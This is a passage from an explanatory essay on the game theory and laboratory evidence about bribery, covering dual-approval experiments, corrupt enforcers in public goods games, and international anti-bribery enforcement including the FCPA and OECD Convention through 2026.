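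Strong groups can still help enforce a wider pact if outsiders hold a whole group responsible for what one member does. Suppose a farmer's bribe would lead another caste to stop hiring anyone from the farmer's caste. The farmer's relatives would then have a reason to prevent the bribe. This works only if the two groups deal with each other enough to make the threat serious.

### Adding a second official

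In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the rule that two people must approve a decision. The 192 participants in Munich kept the same partners for ten rounds. A payer could send up to 12 units, and the official received three times that amount. An official who accepted the money could then spend 4 units to grant a favour worth 16 to the payer. Each favour cost other participants or a charity 24 units.

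In some sessions, two officials made the decision together. They voted separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute before a final vote. They could grant the favour only if they agreed, so either of them could block it.

| Who decided | Favour granted | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **One official** | 25% | 3.2 |
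| **Two officials, each paid in full** | 47% | 3.6 |
| **Two officials, sharing one bribe** | 42% | 4.2 |

If two officials had each been willing to grant the favour 25% of the time and had decided independently, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time. Instead, favours became much more common when officials decided together. Sharing the bribe reduced them slightly, but by much less than deciding together increased them.

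The increase came mainly from cases in which the officials disagreed at first. When each was paid in full, both initially voted for the favour and went on to grant it in 24% of cases, about the same rate as officials deciding alone. They disagreed at first in another 32%, and almost three quarters of those cases ended with the favour granted, even though the official who objected could have blocked it by not changing sides.

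Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out how to make money over ten rounds. They tended to grant the favour after a large transfer and withhold it after a small one, which gave the payer a reason to send more. Of 132 statements in the officials' messages, 56% were arguments for this kind of strategy and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. The officials may also have felt less guilty because they could share the blame, which is how Verbel explains why bribery was more common than embezzlement.

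The experiment gives serious reason for caution about relying on a second official's approval to prevent bribery, but it left out much of what makes that official dangerous to a briber. The second official could block a deal but not report it, and nobody risked punishment. The bribe also reached both officials automatically, whereas a real briber would have to approach the second official without knowing whether that person might call the police.

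Requiring two people on the side paying the bribe may have a different effect. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) tested this in *Do two bribe less than one?* and found that it made no difference when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

### Copying the neighbours

Officials and citizens can also influence people they never deal with, by setting an example. Verma and colleagues simulated this for harassment bribes, with 100 officers and 100 citizens. Each citizen dealt with one officer, who either provided a service honestly or demanded a bribe. Citizens could pay quietly, pay and then complain, or refuse and complain, and only officers risked punishment.

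Suppose an honest officer earns 1, the bribe is 0.5, and 40% of complaints succeed. A successful complaint costs the officer a fine of 2 and the return of any bribe. A corrupt officer earns 1.5 if the citizen pays quietly, but averages 0.5 if the citizen pays and complains, and 0.2 if the citizen refuses and complains. Demanding bribes isn't a dominant strategy, because the officer earns more than an honest one only when the citizen pays and doesn't complain.

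Players in this model imitate others instead of working out their best reply. After each round, everyone compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour, officers with officers and citizens with citizens. A player whose neighbour did better copies that neighbour with a probability equal to the gap between their payoffs divided by the largest gap possible in their population. The largest possible gap between officers is 1.3, so an honest officer who earned 1 and is compared with a corrupt one who earned 1.5 would switch 38% of the time.

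Verma and colleagues then varied the links between citizens without changing the payoffs. When citizens were linked only to people near them, honest officers and complaining citizens tended to form clusters that could spread. Replacing some of these links with random long-distance ones broke up the edges of the clusters, and honest officers took over for a narrower range of bribes and complaint costs. The effect faded as citizens had more links, and disappeared when they were linked to nearly everyone.

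With 1,000 citizens and still 100 officers, or ten citizens per officer, honest officers prevailed less often overall. But random links now helped them, at least when each citizen had few links. If complaining greatly lowers a citizen's payoff, those who complain about a corrupt officer end up worse off than neighbours who quietly pay the same officer, and they start paying too. Links to people who deal with other officers can keep citizens complaining.

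These are simulations, and real citizens may complain out of anger, not because a neighbour profited from complaining. The reversal between the two populations also makes it hard to draw practical advice about social networks. Still, in the model, two societies with identical payoffs can end up with opposite levels of corruption because of who copies whom, an effect that cannot appear in a game between one citizen and one officer.

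### What small games are for

Researchers who use two-player games know that real bribery is more complicated. If Abbink and colleagues had let friends or business partners play together in Bonn, they would have found it harder to tell whether the rare penalty or those ties changed people's behaviour.

The studies that add relationships also depend on small games. Kingston's linked model combines a contest for a favour with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Schikora could measure the effect of adding a second official only by comparing the results with those from a game with only one official.

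This is a good defence of using small games to study one mechanism at a time, but it doesn't justify treating their payoffs as complete. A two-player experiment can show that a rare penalty discourages strangers from bribing, but not that bribing is the best choice for a firm whose suppliers and competitors would find out.

Critics of small games could also explain almost any behaviour after the fact by pointing to an unseen relationship. Their objection is more useful if they specify the relationship and how much the player could gain or lose through it. In the two-firm game without trade, for example, losing business elsewhere would make honesty dominant only if a briber lost more than 30 this way, whatever the rival did.

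## What happens when a group can bribe its own enforcer?

In Kingston's linked games, the clients themselves punish a briber by refusing to trade. Larger groups usually leave punishment to a specialist, such as a tax inspector or a police officer, who may also take bribes.

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The researcher multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Suppose five people have 10 points each and the researcher triples the pot. Every point contributed then returns 0.6 points to each of the five. A member who contributes 10 points ends up 4 points worse off than by keeping them, whatever the others do, so keeping everything is a dominant strategy. If everyone does so, each has 10 points, compared with 30 if everyone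 contributes everything, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with five players.

Players in such experiments typically contribute about half their money at first and less in later rounds. Contributions recover if players can pay to fine each other, but many would rather leave the fining to someone else. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, compares this to watching someone jump a queue and hoping another person will complain. Players may also take revenge on whoever fined them. A leader who does all the fining solves both problems, as long as the leader is honest.

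### How a bribe undoes a fine

Suppose one of the five is a leader who takes 6 points from anyone who keeps their money. The table shows an ordinary member's payoff when the other four all contribute.

| Member's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Contributes 10** | 30 |
| **Keeps 10, no fine** | 34 |
| **Keeps 10, pays the fine of 6** | 28 |
| **Keeps 10, bribes the leader with 3** | 31 |

If the leader always fines free riders, contributing earns 2 points more than keeping the money and is a dominant strategy. If the leader will waive the fine for 3 points, bribing earns 1 point more than contributing. Bribing is better than contributing only if the bribe is below 4 points, the net cost of contributing. A bribe of 5 would be less than the fine, but the member would still earn more by contributing.

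If nobody contributes and all four ordinary members pay the bribe, each of them ends up with 7 points, less than the 10 they would have had without a leader. The leader ends up with 22, also less than the 30 from full cooperation. But by the time the leader receives a bribe, the member has already kept their points, and refusing the 3-point bribe would not add those points to the pot.

Bribing isn't a dominant strategy for the members, because it wastes 3 points if the leader wouldn't have fined them anyway.

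### A leader with three choices

Muthukrishna's essay draws on a 2017 experiment with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich, *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*. In Canada, 274 participants played in groups of four to seven. Each round, every member received 12 points, paid 2 in tax and divided the other 10 between themselves and the pot. In the bribery version, they could also offer points to the leader, whom the computer chose at random each round.

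The leader saw what each anonymous member had done and could accept the member's offer, spend tax money to fine the member, or do nothing. Accepting an offer ruled out a fine, and any offer the leader didn't accept went back to the member. The instructions never used the word "bribe".

To represent differences in a society's economic potential, the researchers also varied the return on each point in the pot, giving every member either 0.3 or 0.6 points. To represent differences in the leader's strength, they had each point of tax spent on fines take either 1 or 3 points from the person fined.

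Allowing bribery cut contributions by 25%, or about 1.4 of the 10 points.

A leader earns 0.3 or 0.6 points from each point contributed to the pot, but a full point from each point given as a bribe. Muthukrishna and colleagues therefore predicted that strong leaders would use their power to raise contributions when bribery was impossible and to extract bribes when it was possible. Strong leaders did receive larger bribes, and their odds of accepting one were about twice those of weak leaders, but when bribery was impossible, a leader's strength barely affected contributions.

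In the essay, Muthukrishna writes that a small bribe from every player makes a leader much richer than a share of the pot would, but this depends on the size of the bribe. In the example above, four bribes of 3 bring the leader 12 points, while four full contributions bring 24.

Some leaders fined people for contributing little, even though the fine earned them nothing and someone else would probably be leader in the next round, so they were not simply maximizing their income. Experience outside the laboratory may also have mattered. Leaders who had lived in countries with a reputation for corruption were more likely to accept bribes, though the estimate was barely statistically significant. Leaders whose families came from such countries were less likely to accept bribes, once the researchers controlled for where the leaders themselves had lived.

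After the game, the researchers asked 194 participants which rules they would prefer. A majority wanted a leader who could fine people, and a majority also wanted bribery to be possible.

### When transparency helped

Two further versions tested transparency. Under partial transparency, members saw how much the leader had put in the pot. Under full transparency, they also saw every member's contribution and offer, without names, and what the leader had done in each case.

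The table shows the approximate change in the average contribution, out of 10 points. The researchers express these changes in standard deviations, each equal to about 3.3 points. The first column of figures compares the bribery game with the game without bribery. The other two show the effect of adding transparency to the bribery game.

| Returns and leader | Allowing bribery | Partial transparency | Full transparency |
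|---|---|---|---|
| **Low returns, weak leader** | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| **Low returns, strong leader** | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| **High returns, weak leader** | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| **High returns, strong leader** | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Full transparency reversed most of the damage from bribery except when returns were low and the leader was weak. It worked best when returns were low and the leader was strong, making contributions almost as high as they were without bribery.

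The size of the fines explains part of this pattern. In a group of five, the leader has 10 points of tax to spend. A weak leader can take an average of 2.5 points from each of the other four members, and a strong leader can take 7.5. Contributing all 10 points costs a member 7 when returns are low and 4 when they are high, so only a strong leader can make free riding unprofitable for everyone at once. A weak leader's fines fall slightly short of the cost of contributing when returns are high and far short when they are low. When returns are low, members under a weak leader therefore have no selfish reason to contribute, even if they learn exactly what everyone else is doing.

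That explains why transparency might do nothing, but not why it would do harm. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that it does harm by revealing how little most people contribute, including the leader, who has little reason to contribute because leaders don't fine themselves. The essay adds that transparency in a poor country with a weak state may let people learn the price of a bribe. But only full transparency revealed the bribes, and it did no harm. *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* (Nautilus, 2017) points out that it is unclear why partial transparency was worse.

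The harmful effect could be due to chance, since it was only about a third of a point and appeared in just one of the eight comparisons in the table. The experiment is much better evidence that transparency can fail to help than that it can backfire.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also tried forcing leaders to contribute all 10 of their points to the pot, a policy inspired by Singapore, which links ministers' pay to the country's economic output. Contributions rose by about 1 point in three of the four settings but fell by 0.8 points in the fourth, where returns were low and the leader was weak. The researchers think these leaders took bribes to recover what they had been forced to contribute. The team is cautious about this result, partly because a leader has an unusually large stake in the pot in such a small group.

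Transparency also had no consequences for a corrupt leader in this experiment, because nobody knew who the leader was and the computer chose the next one at random. In real life, voters might remove an official whom a newspaper had exposed. The experiment tested only whether information about other people's behaviour changes what players do. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) adapted the experiment to use language models as players and found that disclosure had mixed effects.

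### Limiting whom the enforcer can fine

In Muthukrishna's experiment, leaders could fine anyone, including people who had put everything in the pot. They could therefore demand harassment bribes from generous members as well as collusive bribes from free riders. Freidin and colleagues separated the two kinds of bribe by changing the rules on fines.

The participants were 244 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of three citizens and one official. In each round, citizens could contribute up to 20 points. Every point contributed returned 0.39 to each citizen and 0.13 to the official. Where the rules allowed bribery, each citizen could then offer the official a further 5 points. An official who accepted could not fine that citizen. Fining anyone else cost the official 2 points, whatever the size of the fine.

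Under the strict rule, the official could fine a citizen no more than the citizen had kept out of the pot, so full contributors could not be fined. Under the loose rule, the official could take everything a citizen had earned from the contribution stage.

Without bribery, contributions were similar under both rules, averaging 9.9 points under the strict one. Combining bribery with the loose rule cut that average by 3.9 points, or almost 40%. Both low contributors (those below their group's average) and high contributors (those at or above it) gave less. But when bribery was possible, only high contributors gave significantly less under the loose rule than under the strict one.

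| When bribery was possible | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Low contributors who offered a bribe** | 75% | 76% |
| **High contributors who offered a bribe** | 33% | 56% |
| **Average fine for high contributors who offered none** | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Under the loose rule, high contributors who offered a bribe lost 4.2 fewer points to fines than those who didn't. An accepted bribe cost 5 points, slightly more than the average fine for those who offered none. Contributing generously was no longer a safe alternative to bribery.

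Citizens' reactions to fines support this explanation. Under the strict rule, high contributors raised their next contribution by about half a point for each point they were fined. Under the loose rule, they hardly raised it after a fine and became more likely to offer a bribe.

The result under the strict rule is harder to explain. Freidin and colleagues had expected bribery to reduce contributions under both rules, but under the strict one the average didn't fall significantly. A citizen who contributed all 20 points lost a net 12.2 points, while a bribe of 5 gave complete protection, so a selfish citizen who expected a heavy fine for free riding should have contributed nothing and paid the bribe. Citizens who bribed contributed 4.0 points less than the average without bribery, and those who didn't bribe contributed 3.5 points more. Some people seem willing to pay for an honest system if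 it leaves them alone, although the more generous citizens may just have been less inclined to bribe.

Collusive bribery may still do harm under good rules. When bribery was possible, contributions fell by 0.15 to 0.19 points per round under either rule, or about 3 points over 20 rounds. They showed no significant decline when bribery was impossible. A longer game might have shown more damage.

### Can corruption help cooperation?

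*Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (Liu and Chen, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the game from the Canadian experiment, played in a very large population. In the model, people meet in random groups, either contribute or free-ride, and tend to copy those who earn more.

The outcome depends on how much the pot multiplies contributions. In one example, groups have five members, contributing costs 1 point, and the leader's fines average 0.5 points per group and fall only on free riders. Free riding takes over if the multiplier is below 2.5, and contributing takes over if it is above 4.5. Between those values, either can win, depending on how many people contribute at the start. The starting number matters because the leader's budget for fines is fixed, so each free rider pays more when there are few of them. The civil service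 with overstretched investigators had a tipping point for the same reason.

Bribery moves both thresholds. Suppose a bribe is 0.5 points, leaders accept half of all offers, and free riders are 50 percentage points more likely than contributors to make one. The thresholds fall to 2 and 4, so bribery makes cooperation easier. If contributors are instead more likely to offer bribes by the same margin, the thresholds rise to 3 and 5.

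Bribery can help cooperation in this model because free riders who pay a bribe face the same expected fine as before, so the bribe only adds to the cost of free riding. In both laboratory games, however, an accepted bribe protected the payer from a fine, which is the usual reason for paying one. Low contributors in Bahía Blanca bribed more often than high contributors, as the model requires, but allowing bribery never raised average contributions.

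The model and the experiment also differ on the effect of strong leaders. In Canada, stronger leaders lowered contributions when bribery was possible. In the model, if free riders bribe more often than contributors, strong leaders help cooperation when returns are low and can harm it when returns are high. In the examples behind this result, the harm arises because leaders aim 60% of their fines at people who contributed. If all the fines fell on free riders, a stronger leader would always help.

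In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) give corruption a more plausible benefit by having bribes pay for enforcement. Besides contributing or free-riding, people in their model can become enforcers, who contribute to the pot and also pay to punish others. Without bribes, enforcers always earn less than people who contribute but don't punish, so the enforcers disappear and free riders then take over.

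Suppose that, in groups of five, contributing costs a net 0.4 points and being an enforcer costs a further 0.48. When an enforcer meets a free rider, there is an 80% chance that the free rider pays a bribe, which costs 0.5 and is worth 1.5 to the enforcer. Otherwise, the free rider pays a fine of 1. The population then settles at about 73% ordinary contributors, 17% enforcers and 10% free riders. Enforcers earn an average of 0.48 from bribes, which just covers the extra cost of enforcing. Free riders lose an average of 0.4 in bribes and fines, the same amount they save by not contributing.

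This stable mixture is possible only if a bribe is worth more to the enforcer than it costs the payer. Abbink and colleagues made the same assumption in their Bonn experiment, where the official received three times what the payer sent. If the two values are equal, the three types can replace each other in a cycle. Enforcers do well while they can take bribes from many free riders, but as free riders become scarce, enforcers lose their income and ordinary contributors do better. Free riding becomes profitable again once few enforcers remain.

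More corrupt societies tend to have less cooperation and more of other crimes, whereas they should have more cooperation if corruption keeps enforcers working. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (2012) raises this problem for an earlier model by Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán, which predicts that corruption will go with greater wellbeing. The model also predicts that enforcers will be corrupt everywhere, but corruption varies widely between societies. The paper suggests that some societies may be moving from widespread corruption to honest enforcement, a change that is much harder to reverse than to make.

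A government can also fund enforcement without bribes. Muthukrishna's leaders, for example, used taxes to cover the cost of fining people. It could instead pay enforcers for each offender they punish. In the inspection game, doubling the inspector's reward for catching a bribe halved the amount of bribery. But Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying people to punish others made the targets contribute less. They argue that people take a fine as a sign they have broken a social norm only if they don't suspect the punisher of doing it for the money. The groups in their study didn't notice the problem and chose to reward severe punishment, which left them worse off.

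## Do exporting firms and their governments face the same dilemma?

Even an honest government may have a reason not to enforce the law against bribery, because its own firms sometimes pay the bribes while people in another country bear the harm. Suppose the two firms come from different countries and are competing for a contract worth 100, which an official in a third country will award. Each government can stop its own firm from bribing or let it bribe. If a government cares only about its firm's expected profit, its payoffs are the same as the firm's were when the bribe was 20 and there was no penalty. Letting the firm bribe earns it an extra 30 whatever the other government does, so this is a dominant strategy. Both firms then bribe and expect 30 each, compared with 50 if both governments had enforced the law.

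If the winning firm can recover the bribe by overcharging, the governments, like the firms, face no dilemma, because both exporting countries may do better than if neither firm had bribed. The country that awards the contract bears all the harm, so the exporters' governments have no selfish reason to agree on a ban.

### Why a country would let its firms bribe abroad

*Combating Corruption in International Business Transactions* (Celentani, Ganuza and Peydró, 2003) avoids this problem by making every country both a buyer and a seller. Each government in the model awards one contract, and one firm from every country competes for it. An official who takes a bribe lets the firm deliver poor work at the price of good work. The buying country can detect the bribe, but only the firm's home country can punish the firm.

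Suppose there are three countries, and a firm saves 40 by delivering poor work that costs the buyer 100. Each unit of bribe the firm offers raises its chance of corrupting the official by one percentage point, and it pays only if it succeeds. With no penalty, the firm does best to offer 20. If the buyer detects a quarter of bribes and the home country imposes a penalty worth 80, the expected penalty is 20 and the firm offers only 10. Its chance of success falls from 20% to 10%, which saves the buyer 10 on average. If each prosecution costs the home country 40, the home country spends 1 on average.

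Each country has two firms abroad, so if it punishes them for bribery, it loses 2 and each of the other countries gains 10. The table shows a country's gain or loss compared with a world in which no country punishes bribes paid abroad.

| Country's choice | Neither of the others punishes | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishes its firms** | −2 | 8 | 18 |
| **Doesn't punish** | 0 | 10 | 20 |

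Each country's payoff is 2 higher if it doesn't punish its firms for bribes paid abroad, whatever the other two do, so not punishing is a dominant strategy. But each country gets 18 if all three punish their firms and 0 if none does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. In the model, countries do punish their own firms for bribes paid at home, because those bribes harm the country itself.

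These governments gain nothing from their firms' profits abroad, so their only reason not to prosecute is the cost. A government that also wanted its exporters to win contracts would have even less reason to prosecute.

### What a convention changes

The United States was the first country to punish its firms for bribing foreign officials, under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. American firms complained that this put them at a disadvantage, and a 1988 amendment required the government to negotiate similar rules with other countries. This led to the Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Negotiators concluded the convention in 1997, and it now has 46 members.

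A convention can change the governments' game if it takes effect only when enough countries sign. Suppose all three countries in the example above must sign. A country that expects the other two to sign gets 18 by joining them and 0 by refusing, and it loses nothing by signing if they don't. If only two signatures are needed, two countries have a reason to sign and get 8 each, while the third stays out and gets 20.

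If an agreement requires every country to sign, any one country can block it. Celentani and colleagues point out that some governments profit from corruption and would like a convention to fail. In their model, requiring a minimum number of signatories can rule out the most corrupt equilibria, but if the number is too high, the only equilibrium left may be one in which nobody signs. The OECD chose a middle course for its Convention, requiring approval from five of the ten largest exporters among its members, which together had to account for at least 60% of those ten countries' exports.

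Celentani and colleagues prefer a reciprocal convention, under which countries punish their firms only for bribing the officials of other signatories. The third country in the example would then get nothing by staying out, rather than 20, so it would do better to join and get 18. But such a rule would leave firms free to bribe officials in countries that haven't signed, which may include the places where bribery does the most damage.

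All of this assumes that countries enforce the Convention after signing it. A government that has signed still saves 2 by not prosecuting, so signing does not remove the original dilemma. Celentani and colleagues quote Peter Eigen, chairman of the campaign group Transparency International, who complained in 2002 that the Convention had "produced no prosecutions".

The OECD tries to solve this through peer review. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, explain that the first phase of these reviews checks whether a country has passed the right laws and the second whether the country applies them. Phase 3, which began in 2010, concentrates on enforcement. Members publish critical reports on each other, and no single country can block a report. Signatories enforced 259 cases from 2005 to 2009 and 641 from 2010 to 2014.

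Embarrassment can change a government's choice only if it does more harm than enforcement. In the three-country example, any harm above 2 would be enough. In the two-firm example, enforcement costs the country's exporter 30, so a bad report would have to do much more harm.

### When the law binds only one competitor

From 1977 until the Convention took effect in 1999, American firms often competed with rivals whose governments allowed foreign bribery. In the fixed-price game, Firm B still bribes when a law stops only Firm A from doing so, and B's expected profit rises from 30 to 80.

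Arbatskaya and Mialon (2017), in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, get a less obvious result by letting firms choose how much to bribe. A US firm and a foreign firm compete for a contract, and each can spend money on bribes and on better work. Both kinds of spending raise its chance of winning, though never to certainty. The weight that the official gives to bribes, *α*, represents how corrupt the host country is. If the contract is worth *V* and the US firm's chance of winning is *p*, each firm's equilibrium spending on bribery, including any expected fines, is

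*αp*(1 − *p*)*V*.

This is largest when *p* is one half, because extra spending is most likely to change the result when the contest is close. A law that handicaps the US firm therefore has opposite effects depending on which firm was ahead. Suppose a contract is worth 100, the official gives equal weight to bribes and quality, and the law makes each dollar of bribes cost the US firm four dollars, counting fines.

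| | US firm's chance of winning | US firm's bribe | Rival's bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal firms, no law** | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| **Equal firms, law binds the US firm** | 33% | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| **US firm is the favourite, no law** | 80% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| **US firm is the favourite, law binds it** | 67% | 2.8 | 11.1 |

When the firms are equal, the law puts the rival well ahead, so the rival bribes a little less. When the US firm is the favourite, the law makes the contest closer, so the rival bribes more. Total bribery still falls in both cases here, but it can rise if the official cares enough about bribes and the US firm is far enough ahead. If the US firm would win 95% of the time without the law, the law raises total bribes from about 4.8 to 5.4.

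Spending on quality also rises when the law makes the contest closer and falls when the law makes it more lopsided. A law that binds only the US firm therefore either increases its rival's bribery or reduces both firms' spending on quality.

If the law binds both firms, both bribe less. Arbatskaya and Mialon note that the US Act covers many foreign companies, including those that issue shares in the United States. In 2016, foreign firms paid over $2.5 billion in fines under the Act, while US firms paid less than $500 million. One foreign firm, the telecoms company VimpelCom, paid $795 million over bribes in Uzbekistan, in a case on which five European governments cooperated. By then, the law already reached US firms' foreign rivals in many markets.

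### Did American firms lose business?

Arbatskaya and Mialon report that studies disagree on whether the Act made American firms lose business. Hines found in 1995 that US business activity in bribery-prone countries had fallen after 1977. Wei found in 2000 that American investors were no more reluctant to invest in corrupt countries than investors from other OECD countries. In 2008, Cuervo-Cazurra found that American investors invested less in corrupt countries, but only once the Convention was in place. Of two later studies of enforcement, one found no significant link to US investment abroad, and the other found fewer acquisitions of foreign companies after enforcement actions.

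These studies measured different things over different periods, so they may not contradict each other. None of them measured bribery directly. A fall in American investment could mean that firms lost contracts to rivals that bribed, or that they stayed away from places where an employee might get them into trouble.

### Did the bribes move to rivals?

Crippa and colleagues looked for an effect on bribery itself, following up a puzzle from Vietnam. Jensen and Malesky had found that after 2010, bribery there fell sharply among foreign firms from countries that had signed the Convention but rose just as sharply among firms from countries that hadn't. Crippa and colleagues call this rise leakage.

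The market in which ten firms compete for a contract worth 100 shows how leakage could happen. With a bribe of 20, only four firms can bribe at a profit at the same time. If a new law stops two of the four, two other firms can profitably take their place, and the official collects as much as before. Other firms are available to replace them only because bribing is not a dominant strategy here. If it were, they would already have been bribing.

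To test this globally, Crippa and colleagues collected 1,445 cases of alleged cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. Counting all of them would make strict countries look corrupt, because a country that prosecutes its own firms produces more cases. The researchers therefore used only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the firm's home country.

One study compared countries before and after they entered Phase 3 of peer review with countries that had not entered it. Six years after entry, the number of cases per country per year had fallen by about one relative to the comparison group, or 135% of the pre-entry average of 0.74. Signatories' firms can't have cut their bribery by more than 100%, so either their bribery would have grown without Phase 3 or bribery by other firms had increased.

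To separate the two effects, the researchers compared markets by how much firms competed with rivals from countries outside Phase 3. They assumed that rivals had no reason to change their behaviour where there was little such competition, so the whole effect there was due to compliance. They also assumed that compliance was the same everywhere, and attributed any further effect in markets with more competition to leakage. The figures below are percentages of the average number of cases for a pair of countries outside Phase 3.

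| Competition with rivals outside Phase 3 | Total effect | Compliance | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | −100% | −100% | 0% |
| **Medium** | −143% | −100% | +43% |
| **High** | −286% | −100% | +186% |

By these estimates, bribery in the most competitive markets rose among unbound rivals by almost twice as much as it fell among signatories' firms. The difference between low and high competition was statistically significant.

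The evidence for compliance is stronger than the evidence for leakage, because the researchers inferred the rise in rivals' bribery rather than observing it. If bribery was already more common in the more competitive markets, signatories' firms could have cut more of it there, and the extra reduction would appear in the table as leakage. Controls for trade and the size of each economy reduce this concern but don't remove it. The earlier finding from Vietnam makes leakage more believable, since it came from a survey of firms.

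Some firms that appear to comply may also be hiding their bribes. According to Crippa and colleagues, a 2021 study by Chapman and others found that firms in Vietnam whose home countries enforced the Convention were more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses. Bribes paid through a subcontractor are less likely to appear in a database of detected cases.

### Investors who expect a report

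The nine-country experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues tested how enforcement by foreigners affects bribery when nobody can hide. An investor and a public servant start with 35 points each, and a third person from the public servant's country starts with 25. The investor can offer a bribe, *b*, of up to 20 points. If the public servant accepts, the investor ends up with 50 − *b*, the public servant with 30 + *b* and the third person with 10. If the public servant refuses, the investor loses 1 point.

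A self-interested public servant needs at least 5 points to cover the cost of the favour, so the equilibrium bribe is 5. The investor then has 45 points and gets the whole gain from the deal, while the public servant is back at 35.

In the games with a monitor, a report reduced the investor's payoff by 10 points on average. An investor who offered the equilibrium bribe and was certain of being reported would expect 35 points, the same as for acting honestly, so anyone less certain would still gain by bribing. An investor who thought it would take a bribe of 10 to persuade the public servant would expect only 40 points even without a report, and a 50% chance of a report would cancel the gain. The threat of a report therefore deters investors who expect to pay a generous bribe much more easily than those who expect to pay the minimum.

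Bribe offers fell by about 10 percentage points overall. The fall ranged from about 8 points with an American monitor to 13.5 with a German one. Investors thought German monitors were about 9 points more likely than American ones to report them.

German monitors were about 7 percentage points less likely to report than American ones, but that gap could easily be due to chance, so the paper's claim that Americans reported most goes further than its data. It is clearer that the German monitors' behaviour didn't justify their reputation for strictness.

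Monitors were also 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to report an investor from their own country. They had nothing to gain from that investor's success, and the victim was always a foreigner. If people go easier on compatriots even with nothing to gain, a government may find it even harder to prosecute exporters that provide jobs and taxes.

Alysandratos and colleagues conclude that laws like the US Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023, which punishes foreign officials who take bribes, could reduce corruption if the authorities publicize their enforcement. Their results support publicity, since investors responded to what they expected monitors to do. But only investors risked a penalty in the experiment, so it is better evidence about the older Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which punishes firms that pay bribes, than about a law aimed at officials.

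### US enforcement since 2025

If deterrence depends on expectations, announcing a halt to enforcement could matter as much as the number of prosecutions. On 10 February 2025, President Trump signed the White House's *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), an order directing the Attorney General to open no new cases under the Act during a 180-day review, apart from individual exceptions, and to re-examine existing ones. The order's argument that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness" describes the one-sided game from the American firm's point of view.

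The pause on criminal cases lasted four months. On 9 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) gave prosecutors new rules. One of the main factors they must now consider is whether US companies had a fair opportunity to compete, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New DOJ FCPA guidance focused on vindicating US interests abroad*.

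Prosecutors who weighted this factor heavily would concentrate on foreign firms that beat American ones by bribing. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, a law that binds only the foreign firm raises the US firm's chance of winning. It also makes the US firm bribe more if the foreign firm was the favourite, so it would recreate the old problem with the countries reversed.

Enforcement has continued on a reduced scale. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for January 2026* (2026) cites official figures showing that the department brought three corporate cases under the Act in 2025. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) adds that prosecutors dropped some cases just before trial but also indicted a corporation for the first time in 15 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which handles civil cases, had brought no new ones in 2026 by mid-July,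 according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

American companies still face some risk. On 17 July 2026, a US agricultural supply company agreed to pay a penalty of nearly $9.8 million over bribes that customs brokers had paid to Mexican officials to avoid border inspections (A&O Shearman, *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, 2026). In October, two former executives pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Act, and one of the cases involved more than $14 million in alleged bribes to a Brazilian tax official (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026).

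It is too early to tell whether other governments will follow the United States. In the three-country example, not enforcing was already the dominant strategy, so they wouldn't need an American retreat to stop. Governments that keep enforcing must have other reasons, such as their reputation. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European countries intend to uphold the rules even without American involvement. Crippa and colleagues think the answer to unfair competition is to bring more countries into the Convention and make sure they all enforce it.

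Meanwhile, the United States has begun to prosecute foreign officials who take bribes. On 16 November 2026, the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta and three alleged accomplices. According to the allegations described in WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026), a Tennessee company charged clients about $300 each for a service that included getting them consular appointments, and passed part of the money to the consul general in return for priority.

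Prosecutors have not publicly charged the company. WilmerHale suggests this may be because the 1977 Act exempts small payments to speed up routine government work, while the 2023 Act does not. The same payment could then be legal to make but illegal to take, the kind of one-sided liability Basu proposed for harassment bribes.

The 2023 Act would not necessarily stop bribery from shifting to competitors it does not cover. When the official is outside the United States, it covers only bribes from American individuals and firms and from companies with securities on US markets. An official who fears an American prosecution could refuse bribes from these sources and take one from a competitor with no American ties.

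## Do laboratory results tell us about real bribery?

Companies and officials who exchange real bribes risk fines and prison, but most participants in bribery experiments are students who risk losing a few euros. An experimental result has external validity if it also holds outside the experiment. This is hard to check for bribery because real bribes are difficult to observe, which is also why researchers turned to the laboratory.

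### What the laboratory leaves out

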